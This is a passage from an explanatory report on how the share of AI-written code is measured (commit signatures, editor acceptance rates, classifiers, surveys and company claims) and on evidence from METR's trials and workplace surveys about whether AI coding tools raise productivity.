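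METR's 4 percent matches the estimate in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, February 5, 2026), but that estimate covered only public commits, and METR left out the word "public". According to GitHub's *Octoverse*, 81.5 percent of contributions in 2025 were in private repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). Assuming commits split the same way, Claude Code's share of all commits would be 0.7 percent if nobody used it in private projects, and 17 percent if it accounted for 20 percent of private commits.

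AI Focus's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports that Claude Code made 180,000 of 27.7 million public commits in the week of September 29, 2025, and 2.6 million of 57.8 million in the week of March 16, 2026. Claude Code's commits rose 14-fold, but their share rose only sevenfold, to 4.5 percent, because the total doubled. The totals are uncertain. Anthropic puts all GitHub commits in 2025 at about one billion, or 19 million a week, which is fewer than the public commits alone in AI Focus's count, so the two must define a commit differently.

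The most detailed count is *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026), which covers 5,682 repositories behind the open-source packages that other software relies on most. The share of commits with an AI signature rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026, with nearly all of the growth before April. These figures suggest that the forecast by O'Laughlin and colleagues that Claude Code would make more than 20 percent of daily commits by the end of 2026 may be too high, though these packages may not be typical of GitHub.

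The choice of projects affects the result more than the choice of signatures. The research firm RedMonk analyzed 15 large projects and found a rate below 1 percent for the first half of 2026, compared with 4.13 percent in the critical packages. Searching RedMonk's projects for more kinds of signature raised their rate only from 0.54 to 1.05 percent. Applying RedMonk's narrower rules to the critical packages lowered their rate only to 3.57 percent.

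Ten repositories supplied 41 percent of the signed commits, and four-fifths of active repositories had none. The rate for packages on NuGet, a library for Microsoft's programming tools, was 6.84 percent, or 0.88 percent without repositories belonging to Microsoft and related organizations.

These rates are minimums. Of 353 repositories containing instructions for coding agents, 125 had no signed commit all year, so some programmers probably used agents without leaving a signature. The rates can also rise without AI writing more code. Between December and March, monthly commits naming Claude Code as co-author rose from 97 to 2,037, but some of the programmers who made them may previously have used an autocomplete tool that leaves no trace.

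### Accepted suggestions and the origin of the 41 percent

When an AI assistant suggests the next few lines of code, the editor logs whether the programmer accepts or ignores them. ITPro's *GitHub*, an article about GitHub's own data, reports that programmers accepted about 30 percent of GitHub Copilot's suggestions. The rate was 31.9 percent among less active programmers and 26.2 percent among the most experienced.

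An acceptance rate measures how much of the AI's suggested code programmers accept, not how much of their code the AI wrote. Suppose Copilot suggests 1,000 lines, and a programmer accepts 300 and types another 450. The acceptance rate is 30 percent, but AI wrote 300 of the 750 lines, or 40 percent. Programmers may also change or delete lines after accepting them. GitHub's *Research* (2022) on Copilot found that developers didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a good starting point. Editor logs, like a chatbot's logs, cover only the product's own users.

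The most widely repeated share of AI-written code probably began as a figure of this kind. EliteBrains (2026) is one of many websites stating that "41% of all code is now AI-generated". The earliest traceable source is an interview with Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left* reports his claim that AI had generated 41 percent of the code on GitHub, but gives no method.

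*93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* argues that Mostaque took GitHub's figure for Copilot users and applied it to all code. This inference is plausible. GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, told NBC Connecticut that after a year of Copilot, AI wrote about 40 percent of code "where Copilot was enabled". If a quarter of new code came from editors with Copilot switched on, AI would have written 10 percent of new code. Its share of all the code on GitHub would have been far smaller, because most of that code was older than Copilot.

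### Classifiers and the study by Daniotti and colleagues

A classifier looks for AI-written code that nobody has declared. The best-known study of this kind is by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, who analyzed functions, self-contained blocks of code that each do one job, in the programming language Python. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 4,000 functions written by people. Some were from GitHub in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed, and the rest came from two sets of programming problems for testing AI.
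2. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The human and AI versions therefore did similar jobs, which forced the classifier to learn differences in style. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.
3. They trained GraphCodeBERT, an existing model that represents a function's text and the flow of data through it, to tell the two kinds apart. They used 80 percent of the examples for training and the rest for evaluation.
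4. They applied the classifier to 31 million functions from 2019 to 2024, keeping only those in which a commit had changed more than 80 percent of the lines.

The classifier scored 0.964 on a measure called AUC. This means that if it compares a random AI-written function with a random human one, it gives the AI-written function the higher score 96.4 percent of the time. It does not mean that 96.4 percent of its verdicts are right. To correct for wrong verdicts, Daniotti and colleagues used the error rates from their test examples:

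AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the classifier catches 90 percent of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 8 percent of human ones. If it flags 32.6 percent of all functions, the estimated AI share is (32.6 − 8) / (90 − 8), or 30 percent. If programmers' own style has changed since 2018, so that the classifier now wrongly flags 12 percent of human functions, the true share is (32.6 − 12) / (90 − 12), or about 26 percent.

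The study first appeared in 2025. *Science* later published a revised version (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) based on 160,097 developers and over 30 million commits. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* gives the revised results for each country.

| Country | AI share of Python functions, late 2024, first version (%) | Revised version (%) |
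|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.1 | 29 |
| Germany | 24.3 | 23 |
| France | 23.2 | 24 |
| India | 21.6 | 20 |
| Russia | 15.4 | 15 |
| China | 11.7 | 12 |

Germany and France swapped places between versions of the study, so its ranking of countries that close together is unreliable. The gap between the United States and China is much larger, but many Chinese programmers use Gitee, a rival to GitHub, and those on GitHub may not be typical. The US share was about 5 percent in 2022. It jumped after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which is evidence that the classifier was detecting AI rather than a gradual change in human style. The study found no difference between men and women.

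The main weakness is that the classifier was trained on functions written entirely by AI. Programmers often edit AI's code, and newer models may have a different style, so error rates could be higher in real projects than in the test. The study also covers only open-source Python. Its data end before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, so the 29 percent figure is a historical baseline.

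Even so, it shows how much commit signatures can miss. The classifier's US figure for late 2024 is 60 times the share of commits in critical packages that had an AI signature in August 2025, which was 0.48 percent. The two studies cover different projects and use different units, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap unless a lot of AI code is unsigned.

### One program under each definition

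Suppose a programmer accepts 100 AI-suggested lines, deletes 40 of them, rewrites 20 and adds 60 by hand. The finished program has 120 lines: 40 written by AI, 20 drafted by AI and rewritten by the programmer, and 60 written by the programmer.

| Definition | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted lines, out of all lines accepted or typed | 100 / (100 + 20 + 60) | 56% |
| Lines that AI drafted, out of the finished program | 60 / 120 | 50% |
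| Lines that AI wrote and nobody changed | 40 / 120 | 33% |
| Signed commits, if an agent signed the commit | 1 / 1 | 100% |
| Signed commits, if no tool signed it | 0 / 1 | 0% |

The editor's log still includes the 40 deleted lines. A classifier's result depends on how the lines are grouped into functions. If the program has 12 functions of 10 lines each, and the rewritten lines fill two of them, a perfect classifier would report 33 or 50 percent, depending on how it labels those two. If all 120 lines form a single function, it can only report 0 or 100 percent.

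### What DX asks developers

DX's figure comes from a survey, not from a measurement of code. In DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026), developers at more than 500 organizations estimated how much of their merged code (code added to a project's main version) AI had written. The average was 27.4 percent, up from 22 percent a quarter earlier. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) defines AI-authored code as code generated by AI "without major human rewrites". Under that definition, the share in the worked example could be 33 or 50 percent. DX interprets the answers as the share of coding work that developers delegate to AI, not as a literal share of output.

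The newest figure is 52.7 percent for the second quarter of 2026, from DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026). That report gives 34 percent for the first quarter instead of the earlier 27.4 percent, so the rise in one quarter is 19 or 25 points, depending on the baseline. A different way of averaging companies and individuals could explain the revision.

ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* gives a slightly different early figure, 26.9 percent, and attributes it to about 4.2 million developers. Spread over 500 companies, that would average 8,400 developers each, which is hard to reconcile with a sample that includes companies with fewer than 50 employees. The article that traces the 41 percent to Mostaque recommends this figure as "more defensible". It is more defensible than the 41 percent, but it also rests on what developers believe.

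### What the AI companies claim

Google's series of figures is the longest. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* puts the AI-generated share of new code at 25 percent in October 2024, 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026. The 75 percent figure was still current in October, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The headline of Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling this code "AI-Generated & Approved By Engineers", which doesn't show how much the engineers changed it before approving it.

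Microsoft's figure is older and vaguer. *Is 30% of Microsoft's Code Really AI-Generated?* quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, as estimating "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today". Taken literally, this covers all the code Microsoft stores, some of it decades old, whereas Google's figure covers only new code. Nadella also said "written by software", which could include code generated by conventional programs. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly* still repeated the 30 percent figure in 2026.

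The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) attributes that figure to Greg Brockman. JBizNews' *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes him as saying that agents went from writing 20 percent "of your code" to 80 percent during December. "Your" may refer to programmers in general rather than to OpenAI.

Anthropic defines its figure most clearly. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company says its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more are higher because they include scripts and experimental code. Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) reports an earlier company estimate of 70 to 90 percent.

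The denominator was already causing confusion in autumn 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90 percent of code at the company, then added that this applied to many teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws partly on conversations with employees, estimated about 50 percent of merged lines, and closer to 90 percent when also counting scripts that programmers run once and discard. Both figures can be right, because if AI writes 50 of every 100 merged lines and another 400 lines of throwaway scripts, its share of the total is 450 / 500, or 90 percent.

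Anthropic's 80 percent figure is probably too low for merged code. The company reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, the rest would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024, and engineers probably don't write more by hand now than they did then. Anthropic acknowledges that its system misses some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes other automatically generated lines.

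### Why a share of code is not adoption, satisfaction or productivity

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how many programmers use it. If AI writes 30 percent of a company's code, every programmer may use it for 30 percent of their work, or 3 in 10 may use it for everything. DX reports that more than 90 percent of developers have adopted AI, but it puts AI's share of code at only 52.7 percent. A high share also doesn't mean that programmers like the tools, since DX lists employers' mandates among the reasons the share has increased.

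These measures are just as weakly linked to productivity. If AI's 29 percent share of all code had been entirely in addition to what programmers already wrote, output would have risen by about 40 percent (1 / 0.71). Daniotti and colleagues estimate that output, measured in commits, rose by 3.6 percent. The least experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for experienced ones, but only the experienced group produced significantly more. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

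One reason is that AI tends to write longer code. DX found that the median size of a pull request, a proposed change awaiting review, grew from 44 to 72 lines in a year, a rise of 64 percent that DX describes as nearly doubling. Another reason is that reviewing code takes time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but that slower reviews kept some of the gain from reaching finished software.

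Each measure is still useful for tracking change over time, provided its method stays the same. Google's three figures are good evidence of rapid growth at Google, even though they can't be compared with Anthropic's. Commit signatures are the best public source on how quickly agents are spreading through open-source projects, and toolmakers can use editor logs to check whether their suggestions are improving. Of these methods, only classifiers can compare countries without relying on programmers to declare their use of AI, but researchers need to retrain them as models change and then recalculate the earlier years with the new version.

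## METR's trials: programmers felt faster and were measured slower

METR began two randomized trials in 2025 to measure directly whether AI makes programmers faster. In the first, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had cut their time by about 20 percent. The second suggested that AI saved time, but so many programmers avoided working without AI that METR considers the result unreliable.

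### How the first trial worked

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects through professional networks, Reddit and GitHub. Of the 51 people who filled out an interest form, about 20 had enough experience and time, and 16 were included in the results. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid participants $150 an hour.

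Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up those longer than about two hours where possible.
2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it for the project's normal review. Afterwards the developer reported the hours of active work before and after the review.

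Most participants received a subscription to Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, and basic training during a half-hour call. They mainly used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. On tasks that allowed AI, they could also use other AI tools or work without AI.

The coin flip makes it possible to isolate the effect of AI. If developers had chosen when to use AI, they might have used it for tedious work and done the interesting parts by hand, and any difference in time could have come from the tasks themselves. Random assignment puts similar proportions of hard and easy tasks in both groups, apart from chance. The developers also defined each task before the coin flip, so generating more code or splitting one task into three wouldn't by itself make AI look productive.

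Chance did leave a small imbalance. The 136 tasks with AI had an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the 110 tasks that prohibited it. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI)

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on a task and 0 otherwise, so for tasks with the same forecast difficulty, e^β is the ratio of the time taken with AI allowed to the time taken without it. The estimated ratio was 1.19, meaning that tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). The raw ratio of average times was 1.34, and a cruder adjustment, dividing it by 116/106, gives a similar estimate of 1.22.

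The 19 percent slowdown is the effect of allowing developers to use AI, whether or not they used it. In the screen recordings that the researchers labeled, developers used no AI on 16 percent of the tasks that allowed it. If permission had no effect on those tasks, the slowdown on the rest was about 23 percent.

### Why the developers did not notice

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
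|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast before each task | −24% |
| The developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Developers overestimated AI's benefit by 39 percentage points. This overestimate is better supported than the slowdown itself. Developers would still have been off by 22 points if the true effect was at the favorable end of the interval, with tasks taking 2 percent longer, and by 20 points if AI made no difference.

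The outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the programmers', although METR gave the experts details of the trial and offered them money for accuracy. The experts had no performance of their own to defend, so a wish to look good can't fully explain the optimism.

No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so each had to estimate the time saved by imagining how long the work would have taken the other way. Each gave a single figure for the whole study. Exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after the last task, so poor memory may also have affected the estimates.

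Becker and colleagues analyzed 74 usable screen recordings, covering 84 hours, and found that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, reviewing AI's output, waiting and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI's output took about 9 percent of their time, and waiting took about 4 percent. Developers may easily forget this time, though the trial did not test that.

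Another possible explanation is that AI made the work easier. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, while others noticed no difference. After the study ended, 69 percent kept using Cursor, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that they got some value from it, even if not speed. A developer could reasonably prefer a slower method that is less tiring, and might also think the easier work took less time.

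The developers were much better at comparing tasks with one another. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. Where developers expected AI to save at least a third of their time, they were no slower with it, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. They evidently had some idea of which tasks suited AI but greatly overestimated the average benefit. Survey answers about where AI helps most may therefore deserve more trust than answers about how many hours it saves.

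In the LessWrong forum discussion *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one commenter says the trial shows that the remembered experience of a speed-up is "unambiguously wrong". That is fair as a description of the average but too strong for any one participant, because each completed only about 15 tasks, and the researchers estimate that a quarter of participants did work faster with AI.

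### The objections to the first trial

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. The five were developers' overconfidence in AI, which may have led them to use it too much; their familiarity with their own projects; the size and complexity of those projects; AI's unreliability; and its lack of access to unwritten knowledge about the code. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions, and 56 percent of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI's code. The researchers warn that most of the comparisons behind these findings use too few tasks to be more than suggestive.

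Sixteen developers is a small sample. The 246 tasks limit the role of chance in the coin flips, but they don't make 16 volunteers representative of millions of programmers, and Becker and colleagues don't claim that they do. They also recalculated the interval in ways that account for several tasks coming from the same person. Most of these gave similar results, but resampling both developers and tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval stops only 2 points short of zero, so a wider one makes it less certain that there was a slowdown at all.

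Critics also suggest that inexperience may explain the slowdown, since only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor, although 93 percent had used tools like ChatGPT. Becker and colleagues reply that those with Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, and that leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI changed little. The study had too few heavy Cursor users to show whether long practice helps. At first, only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that person was about 25 percent faster with AI. A second developer, who later corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours, was slower with AI, and including their tasks brings the estimated effect for the experienced group to about zero.

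The researchers largely agree with their critics about mature codebases. Someone who has maintained a project for five years knows where changes belong, while the AI works like a new contributor. Developers slowed down more on kinds of tasks they knew well. Earlier trials that used small, self-contained exercises had found speed-ups of 21 and 56 percent. Becker and colleagues consider their result compatible with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code.

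Objections about measurement fare less well:

- Self-reported hours could be wrong. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25 percent by recording length and 24 percent by the developers' reports.
- Some tasks had not been through review by the end, so the researchers filled in the missing time with averages. Extreme assumptions in either direction gave slowdowns of 14 and 23 percent.
- Developers could have used AI secretly. The researchers found 3 cases in 54 recordings of tasks that prohibited it.
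- AI might have tempted developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47 percent more code per forecast hour with AI, a difference that could be due to chance, but those who reported expanding their tasks had a smaller slowdown than the rest.

The slowdown measured in 2025 applies to early-2025 tools. Developers completed most of the tasks that February and March, using models that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Becker and colleagues wrote at the time that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects. The trial is still strong evidence that experienced programmers can misjudge their own speed, but it doesn't show how AI affects their speed in late 2026.

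### The second trial and its minus signs

METR began a new trial in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial used the same basic method but different participants, projects and pay.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
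| Tasks | 246 | more than 800 |
| Projects | large and mature | 143, including smaller and newer ones |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% (+2 to +39) | returning: −18% (−38 to +9); new: −4% (−15 to +9) |

METR reports the returning developers' result in the second trial as "a speedup of -18%". The minus sign refers to time, so their tasks took 18 percent less time. The estimate for this group therefore changed direction from the first trial, which found a slowdown of about 19 percent. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, states that the estimate was "essentially unchanged", probably because the -18% was mistaken for another slowdown.

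Other readers got the direction right but ignored the uncertainty. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that announced an 18 percent productivity boost, because METR had said its data were too compromised for a reliable result. The 18 percent figure is also slightly off, since doing the same work in 82 percent of the time means doing 22 percent more work per hour.

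Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group. The evidence for an improvement between the trials is stronger. Returning developers took 0.82 times as long with AI as without it, compared with 1.19 times for all 16 developers in the first trial. The ratio of these figures is 0.69, and if the two estimates are independent, its 95 percent interval is about 0.50 to 0.95, which excludes 1. But six of the original developers did not return, and those who did may have differed from them in how well they used AI.

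Many of the new recruits worked on smaller, newer projects, where the first trial suggested that AI should help more, yet their estimated saving was lower. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. The later trial may also have missed the work on which AI helped them most.

### Why METR does not trust the second result

The coin flip could prevent bias only among the tasks that developers submitted. By late 2025, METR had trouble finding developers who would do half their work without AI, even when they could choose the tasks and earn $50 an hour for them. Those most convinced of AI's value were the most likely to decline. After the first trial, one participant had already said they probably wouldn't take part again because they didn't want to work without AI.

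Those who did take part held back some of their work, which in survey terms is a coverage problem. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers told METR they had chosen not to submit certain tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has work that would take 100 hours without AI. Tasks worth 70 of those hours go into the trial, and AI saves 4 percent on them. Tasks worth the other 30 hours stay out, and AI cuts their time in half. The true saving is

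0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 50 = 17.8

or about 18 percent, while the trial reports 4. The closeness to the returning developers' 18 percent is a coincidence. METR knows what share of developers withheld tasks, but the share of hours and the saving of 50 percent in this example are assumptions.

The same formula gives an upper limit of 33 percent for the overall saving, reached if AI did the withheld 30 hours of work instantly. The true effect could be larger only if developers withheld more than 30 percent of their work, or if the developers who didn't take part gained far more than those who did.

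Lower pay probably made both kinds of selection worse, since a programmer might do a tedious job without AI for $150 an hour but refuse for $50. METR's interviews suggest that rising expectations of AI were the main cause, but pay fell by two-thirds between the trials, so no one can cleanly separate the two effects.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose each group has ten tasks, nine short and one long. Without AI, the short ones take 2 hours each and the long one takes 10, for an average of 2.8 hours. With AI, they take 1.8 and 5 hours, for an average of 2.12, so AI saves 24 percent. If the developer abandons the long task in the group without AI, that group's average falls to 2 hours and AI appears to make the work 6 percent slower. METR adjusts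 for forecast times, which would remove much of this error, provided the developer had predicted that the task would be long.

Agents also made the time spent on a task harder to define. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another for 40 minutes while it runs. Counting those minutes toward both tasks would make work with AI look slower than it was. Counting them only toward the second task is closer to the instruction to report active work, but people who switch between several agents may not know how long they spent on each. Some developers told METR that the quality of the finished work, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had AI. The trial could therefore understate AI's benefit if the work done with it was better, or overstate the benefit if the work was worse.

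METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up. That seems right for refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished work, because these remove cases where AI would probably have helped most. Based on conversations with participants, METR also believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

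### A reanalysis by task and developer

METR published the data, and an analyst who writes as TFD used them to look for variation in the speed-up that would let selection bias the results. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a speed-up of 6 percent across the whole sample. The speed-up was 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5 percent on the rest. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25 percent.

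These results support METR's diagnosis, because AI did save more on tasks where developers expected it to save more. They also suggest that selection may have hidden less of the saving than the example above implies. If AI saved only 12 percent on the withheld tasks, the total saving would be 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12, or 6.4 percent. The withheld tasks were probably more extreme than the submitted ones, so the saving on them could be well above 12 percent. But the first trial showed that developers' expectations are a poor guide to how far above.

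TFD also tried a rough correction, assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. Adding the 7-point difference between the two kinds of tasks to the whole sample's 6 percent gives 13, and the average of 6 and 13 is 9.5. Doing the same with the best developer's 25 percent gives 28.5. The midpoint of 9.5 and 28.5 is 19, close to the published 20 percent. TFD chose values that favor a large speed-up, including the one-hour cutoff, and does not offer 20 percent as a best guess. The analysis gives no confidence intervals, and the highest of 57 estimates would stand out to some degree through luck alone. Still, the exercise shows that a plausible amount of selection could account for the gap between 6 and 20 percent.

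### METR's redesign and its results so far

METR listed several ways to continue. It could run shorter, more intensive trials and pay more, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It could give everyone the same task, so that developers couldn't withhold work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce the withholding of tasks, but developers would have even more reason to refuse the group without AI. That trial would also be less precise, because it would compare dozens of developers instead of hundreds of tasks. METR could also test agents working alone, study records of AI use or ask better survey questions. In February 2026, it examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff to see whether such records could set an upper limit on productivity gains.

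METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, a 67 percent saving in time. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but would never have spent a week on it.

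The overconfidence in the first trial gives little basis for correcting the threefold figure, because the respondents, tools and tasks were all different, and people may have misjudged their speed by a different amount. The result would also depend on the method. Subtracting 39 points from a 67 percent time saving leaves 28 percent, or about 1.4 times the speed. Tasks in the first trial took about 1.5 times as long as developers believed (1.19 / 0.80), and applying that ratio instead gives about twice the speed.

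METR has doubts about the survey answers. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater increase in value. METR could inspect public work for two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, relied instead on Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code and inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output there. Others at METR dispute this conclusion.

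METR's newest experiment, the pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning, or further training, an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

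Everyone in the pilot had the same task and nobody had to give up AI, which avoids the two main problems of the second trial. The task is narrow, though, with a result that a computer can time, and it reveals little about maintaining a million-line project. The pilot also compares one model with another, so it shows rapid improvement between them but not how much faster either makes people than working without AI. To update the 2025 figure, METR would need a third group with no AI and would have to find programmers willing to join it.

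## Do users gain: company trials, worker reports and executives' answers

METR's trials measured individual tasks, but employers mostly want to know whether AI makes a whole company more productive. Workers and executives seem to disagree about whether it does. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65 percent of employees at organizations that had implemented AI thought it had improved their productivity and efficiency. About six months earlier, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries and found that 89 percent reported no effect on their firm's productivity over three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment.

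| | Gallup | Yotzov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2026 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Who answered | US employees at organizations that had implemented AI | senior executives, whether or not their firm used AI |
| Whose productivity | the employee's own | the whole firm's |
| Period | not specified | the past three years |
| Measure | a positive effect of any size | change in the volume of sales per employee |
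| Share reporting a gain | 65% | at most 11% |

### Why both results can hold

Gallup's 65 percent excludes employees whose organization had not implemented AI or who did not know whether it had. In the same quarter, 47 percent of employees said their organization had integrated AI, so about 31 percent of all employees reported a gain (0.65 × 47). The 17 percent who called the effect "extremely positive" amount to about 8 percent of all employees.

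The executives' answers include firms that don't use AI, but that matters less. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, so even if every firm that reported a change in productivity was among them, they would make up only 16 percent of AI-using firms (11 / 69).

The two surveys also cover different periods. The three years the executives reported on began around the release of ChatGPT, when hardly any firm used generative AI, and ended before most of the growth in coding agents. Employees answering Gallup in May 2026 were probably thinking of the tools they used that month.

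An employee who saves ten minutes a day can truthfully report a positive effect, but an executive would struggle to detect that saving in sales figures, which change for many other reasons. The executives chose among five answers, from a large negative effect to a large positive one, with 5 percent as the boundary between small and large. Yotzov and colleagues counted small effects as 2.5 percent and large ones as 7.5 percent, which gave an average gain of 0.29 percent. If every firm that answered "no impact" had gained 1 percent without noticing, the true average would be about 1.2 percent.

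The most useful evidence comes from December 2025, when Yotzov and colleagues asked around 3,000 American workers the same question about sales per employee that they had asked executives. Workers reported an average gain of 0.49 percent over the past three years, compared with 0.24 percent among American executives. The gap is only a quarter of a percentage point, so most of the conflict with Gallup comes from differences in what the surveys asked. The figures call for some caution because the averages for Australian executives are identical to those for American workers, at 0.49 percent for the past three years and 0.92 percent for the next three. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

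An earlier abstract by Yotzov and colleagues gave a lower figure for the same executives. It put the share of firms reporting no impact "on either employment or productivity" at more than 80 percent, while the revised abstract gives nine in ten. Both can be right, because if just over 90 percent saw no effect on employment and 89 percent saw none on productivity, the share that saw neither effect could be as low as 79 percent.

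### Executives who report seven times as much

Executives also disagree with one another. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives through a panel of chief financial officers that Duke University runs with two Federal Reserve banks. According to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, these executives credited AI with raising labor productivity by 1.8 percent on average in 2025 and expected 3.0 percent in 2026. The 2025 figure is more than seven times the 0.24 percent that American executives gave Yotzov and colleagues, and it covers one year instead of three.

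Wording is a likely cause. According to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Codebook*, the question listed several outcomes, including labor productivity, and executives picked a range for each, but Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee. An executive whose staff finish reports faster could say labor productivity rose even if the company sold no more.

The CFO study supports this explanation. In the research review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas (2026) notes that Baslandze and colleagues also calculated AI's effect from revenue. By that measure, the gain in 2025 was about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services, and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. These figures are much closer to the 0.24 percent. Baslandze and colleagues think the rest of the perceived gain may show up in revenue later. The executives may also have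 overestimated it, and one year of data cannot separate the two explanations.

Such questions will probably become harder to answer. Economic Innovation Group points out that firms that adopt AI often make other investments at the same time, so the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it is to separate their effects.

### Which workers report gains

Kemp reports that in Gallup's results for the second quarter of 2026, 77 percent of employees who used AI for coding said it had improved their productivity, compared with 68 percent of those who used it for writing and editing. The gap was wider between people with few uses and people with many, with 45 percent of those with one or two uses reporting a gain, compared with 90 percent of those with seven or more. Kemp cautions that people who already find AI valuable may look for more ways to use it, so giving a reluctant employee seven uses would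 not necessarily produce the same result.

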